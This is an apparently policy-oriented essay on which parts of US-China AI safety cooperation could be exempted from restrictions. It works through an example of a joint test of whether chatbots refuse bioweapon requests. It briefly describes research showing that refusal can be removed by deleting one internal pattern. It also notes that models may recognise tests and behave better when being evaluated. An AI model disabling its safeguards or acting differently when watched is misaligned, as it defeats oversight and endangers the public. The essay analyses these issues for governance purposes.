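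Sharing a method for measuring computing power does little to help a partner build more capable models. The larger danger is that the work could expose other secrets. Engineers who build a meter into a chip may need to know how the chip works, and an inspector in a data center will see some of its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

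Cryptography may reduce the need for inspectors. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that rivals use this kind of method to monitor each other remotely, but warns that developing advanced models with an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes investment in prototype verification methods among the steps toward a formal agreement, which makes sense because governments cannot rely on a method that engineers have not shown to work.

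Shared protocols are written procedures that specify details such as how often to repeat a test and what to record. Partners mostly write down what both already know, so they give away little. The main risk is commercial, since companies often push for standards that suit their own products. A very detailed protocol could also reveal the contents of a secret test, but partners can leave those details out.

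Incident reporting requires a shared definition of an incident and an agreement on who tells whom. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes how about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A useful warning about such an attack would explain how other companies could recognize it, but not how OpenAI trained the agents. The sender might also need to withhold details of a software flaw until someone fixes it.

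Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that an alert system would require recognition of shared vulnerabilities, but not strategic trust. It would still need people to answer alerts. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after U.S. planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. As of mid-November 2026, public statements about the new channel had not explained who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Researchers could start on the definitions without waiting for those decisions.

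### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a model to try to explain how it produces its answers. For example, they might look for the internal pattern that appears when a model recognizes a dangerous request. Siddiqui and colleagues found concern about unexplained AI decisions in both countries, and the Chinese company SenseTime wrote about "interpretability risk".

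The danger depends largely on which model the partners study, because they need access to its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. If the model has been openly released, its weights are already public, and a partner learns only the method and the findings. The same research on a company's private model could expose the weights, which are the company's most valuable property.

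Findings about public models can still be misused. In 2024, researchers studied 13 openly released chatbots and found that a single internal pattern in each one controlled much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Removing the pattern could make the models comply. The discovery helps engineers understand why safeguards are fragile, but it also gives people an efficient way to remove them. Such work probably transfers little capability directly, although a better understanding of models could eventually help companies build better ones. An exemption could reasonably cover interpretability work on public models if it required a review before the partners release a method for disabling safeguards.

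### How human feedback improved products

Training models to follow people's intentions carries the greatest risk of capability transfer, as the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The main model is then trained to produce answers that score well. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores one point higher, that chance is about 73 percent.

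"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences," published in 2017, presented a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to express as a formula. The method trained a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. OpenAI later applied it to its language model GPT-3, and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a retrained version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original with 175 billion. Later that year, the company used a similar method to train ChatGPT.

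An official who exempted the method as safety research in 2017 would therefore have exempted one of the techniques that made chatbots popular. A joint laboratory would also have passed on practical skills that the paper left out, such as how to instruct the people who compare a model's answers and how to keep the model from earning high scores with bad ones.

Some training research separates safety from usefulness more than other work does. A Peking University team used one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. Partners could share examples of harmful answers for the harm model without sharing their best methods for the helpfulness model. But the resulting chatbot would be a better product, which is why Bucknall and colleagues cite this work as a case where safety and performance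 improve together. A blanket exemption should leave out training methods, even if officials sometimes approve a particular project.

### Dangerous abilities and stolen weights

Tests for dangerous abilities check whether a model could, for example, find flaws in software or help someone make a pathogen. Testers have to get the model's best performance to learn how much harm it could do, and their methods can also make it better at ordinary tasks. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

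A partner could also learn which steps in making a weapon experts consider most difficult. A partner with free access to a private model could collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a practice called distillation. Lim and Kok report that three U.S. agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in September 2026, which China denied. American companies are cautious with each other too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

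Many other tests involve no such secrets. Partners could measure how often models invent facts or give biased answers in English and Chinese, work that would benefit from knowledge of both languages. Castro (2025) argued in the China Daily essay *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* that the two countries need not duplicate research on how models behave and how to stress-test them. Daniel Castro is a vice president of ITIF, so his essay offers a clue to what ITIF's proposed exception might cover.

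Protecting model weights is a security problem, because a thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Both governments want to keep advanced models away from criminals and terrorists. Each also has reason to fear that the other will steal from it, so neither can reveal how its companies guard their models.

American and Chinese researchers could still work together on general standards, such as how an auditor can confirm that a company protects its model weights without seeing them. Cryptographers have long published their methods while keeping the keys secret. Better security would not make Chinese models more capable, but it could make it harder for American intelligence agencies to find out what those models can do, a drawback that supporters of joint security research would have to accept.

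### A joint test on biological weapons

Suppose an American university and Peking University want to test whether chatbots refuse to help people make biological weapons. The subject already concerns both countries. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) discusses Brookings' unofficial dialogue with Chinese experts and mentions biological risks among the shared concerns. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

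Working together would let the universities test more requests, in more ways and in both languages. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 independent attempts, a test with 100 attempts has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5 percent.

The universities could make the test safer by counting only whether a model refuses, without checking whether its answers would work. They would then need fewer secrets about biology, but would count a useless answer as a failure of the safeguards. The test could also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because some models can recognize when they are being tested and behave better than usual.

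| Part of the test | What the partner could learn | Whether to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a refusal and rules for scoring | Very little | Yes |
| General requests that contain no technical detail | Very little | Yes |
| Expert requests about particular steps | Which steps matter most | No, each side writes and keeps its own |
| New ways around safeguards | How to misuse models already in service | Only after developers have had time to respond |
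| Openly released models | Little that the partner could not find out alone | Yes |
| Unreleased models | Their abilities and weaknesses | No, each side tests its own |
| Full answers from models that comply | Possibly how to make a weapon | No, delete them after scoring |
| Overall refusal rates | Which models have weak safeguards | Yes, after warning the developers |

### The same test under five exemptions

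An exemption should name activities, such as scoring refusals, rather than dangers. A list of exempt topics would be the simplest rule, but its wording could cause problems. If it included "tests of AI safeguards", the universities could begin at once, but they could also exchange expert requests and dangerous answers. If it excluded "information related to biological weapons", a cautious university might forbid even the general requests. Tsinghua CISS suggests dividing government talks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Those categories could organize a meeting, but an exemption for "misuse" would cover both the harmless and the dangerous parts of this test.

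The exemption's drafters also need to specify whether a topic list overrides limits on particular partners. Export controls offer a useful precedent. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration let American companies work with Chinese entities on technical standards. The rule depended on the purpose of the work and covered even some companies on the Entity List.

Requiring researchers to publish everything would prevent them from secretly helping a Chinese company. This condition would suit work on verification software or a definition of an incident. In the biological test, though, it would force the universities to publish the expert requests and any dangerous answers. Companies could also train their models on the published questions, which would make a good score mean little.

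Publishing only the methods and overall results would be safer, but if the government required the universities to withhold some results, the project might lose the export-control exemption for fundamental research and need a license. A rule requiring publication would also discourage companies from taking part. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that some may keep safety methods private to gain an advantage or avoid bad publicity.

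If the exemption approved institutions instead of topics, researchers would know clearly whom they could work with. Peking University, which is on neither of the main restricted lists, might qualify. But approval would not specify which parts of the test to keep apart, so the university's scientists could receive the expert requests along with the scoring rules. The rule would also exclude a careful team at an unapproved university, even if the team wanted to work only on definitions. Institutional approval would work better as an additional check than as the whole exemption.

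A license for each project could set the conditions the test needs. Officials could allow public models and general requests, require each side to keep its expert requests to itself, and order the universities to delete dangerous answers. But reviewers would need to understand both biology and AI, and companies might replace the models during a review as slow as Canada's. A one-year license that covered new public models would reduce the delay. The funding agency would still have to accept the license, because an export license does not cancel a ban on spending grant money with a listed partner.

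A channel between government institutes would suit the most sensitive parts. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a Chinese counterpart could each test their own country's private models and exchange overall results. The American and British institutes have already tested an unreleased OpenAI model together, but those two countries are allies. Bessent expects the new dialogue to lead to an exchange of testing methods, which could be a first step.

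The channel would exclude university researchers unless the governments invited them, and either government could close it during a dispute. It would also depend on companies, which control the unreleased models. Washington has suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Neither institute could easily tell whether the other was reporting its results honestly, so research on verification would also be useful here.

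### Combining the rules

Different parts of the biological test need different rules. A workable exemption could give standing permission for joint work on definitions, scoring rules and verification software, provided the partners publish it. The same permission could cover tests of public models that involve no sensitive biology. Universities would need a license for tests that used unpublished ways around safeguards, and only government institutes would exchange results on unreleased models. Neither side would share its expert requests or dangerous answers with the other.

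The permission would do little for safety researchers at Fudan or Shanghai Jiao Tong unless it covered partners on the restricted lists, perhaps with an exception for military institutions and weapons laboratories. Each funding agency would also have to recognize it. The National Science Foundation could add it to the grant guidance it is now revising, but that would not let a Defense Department grantee work with either university.

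Researchers could do part of the work without an exemption. An American team could publish the general requests and scoring rules, and a Chinese team could use them on its own models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even research by one country could make everyone's practices safer, since no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. Separate tests would reveal less to a partner, but it would be harder to find out why the teams' results differed.
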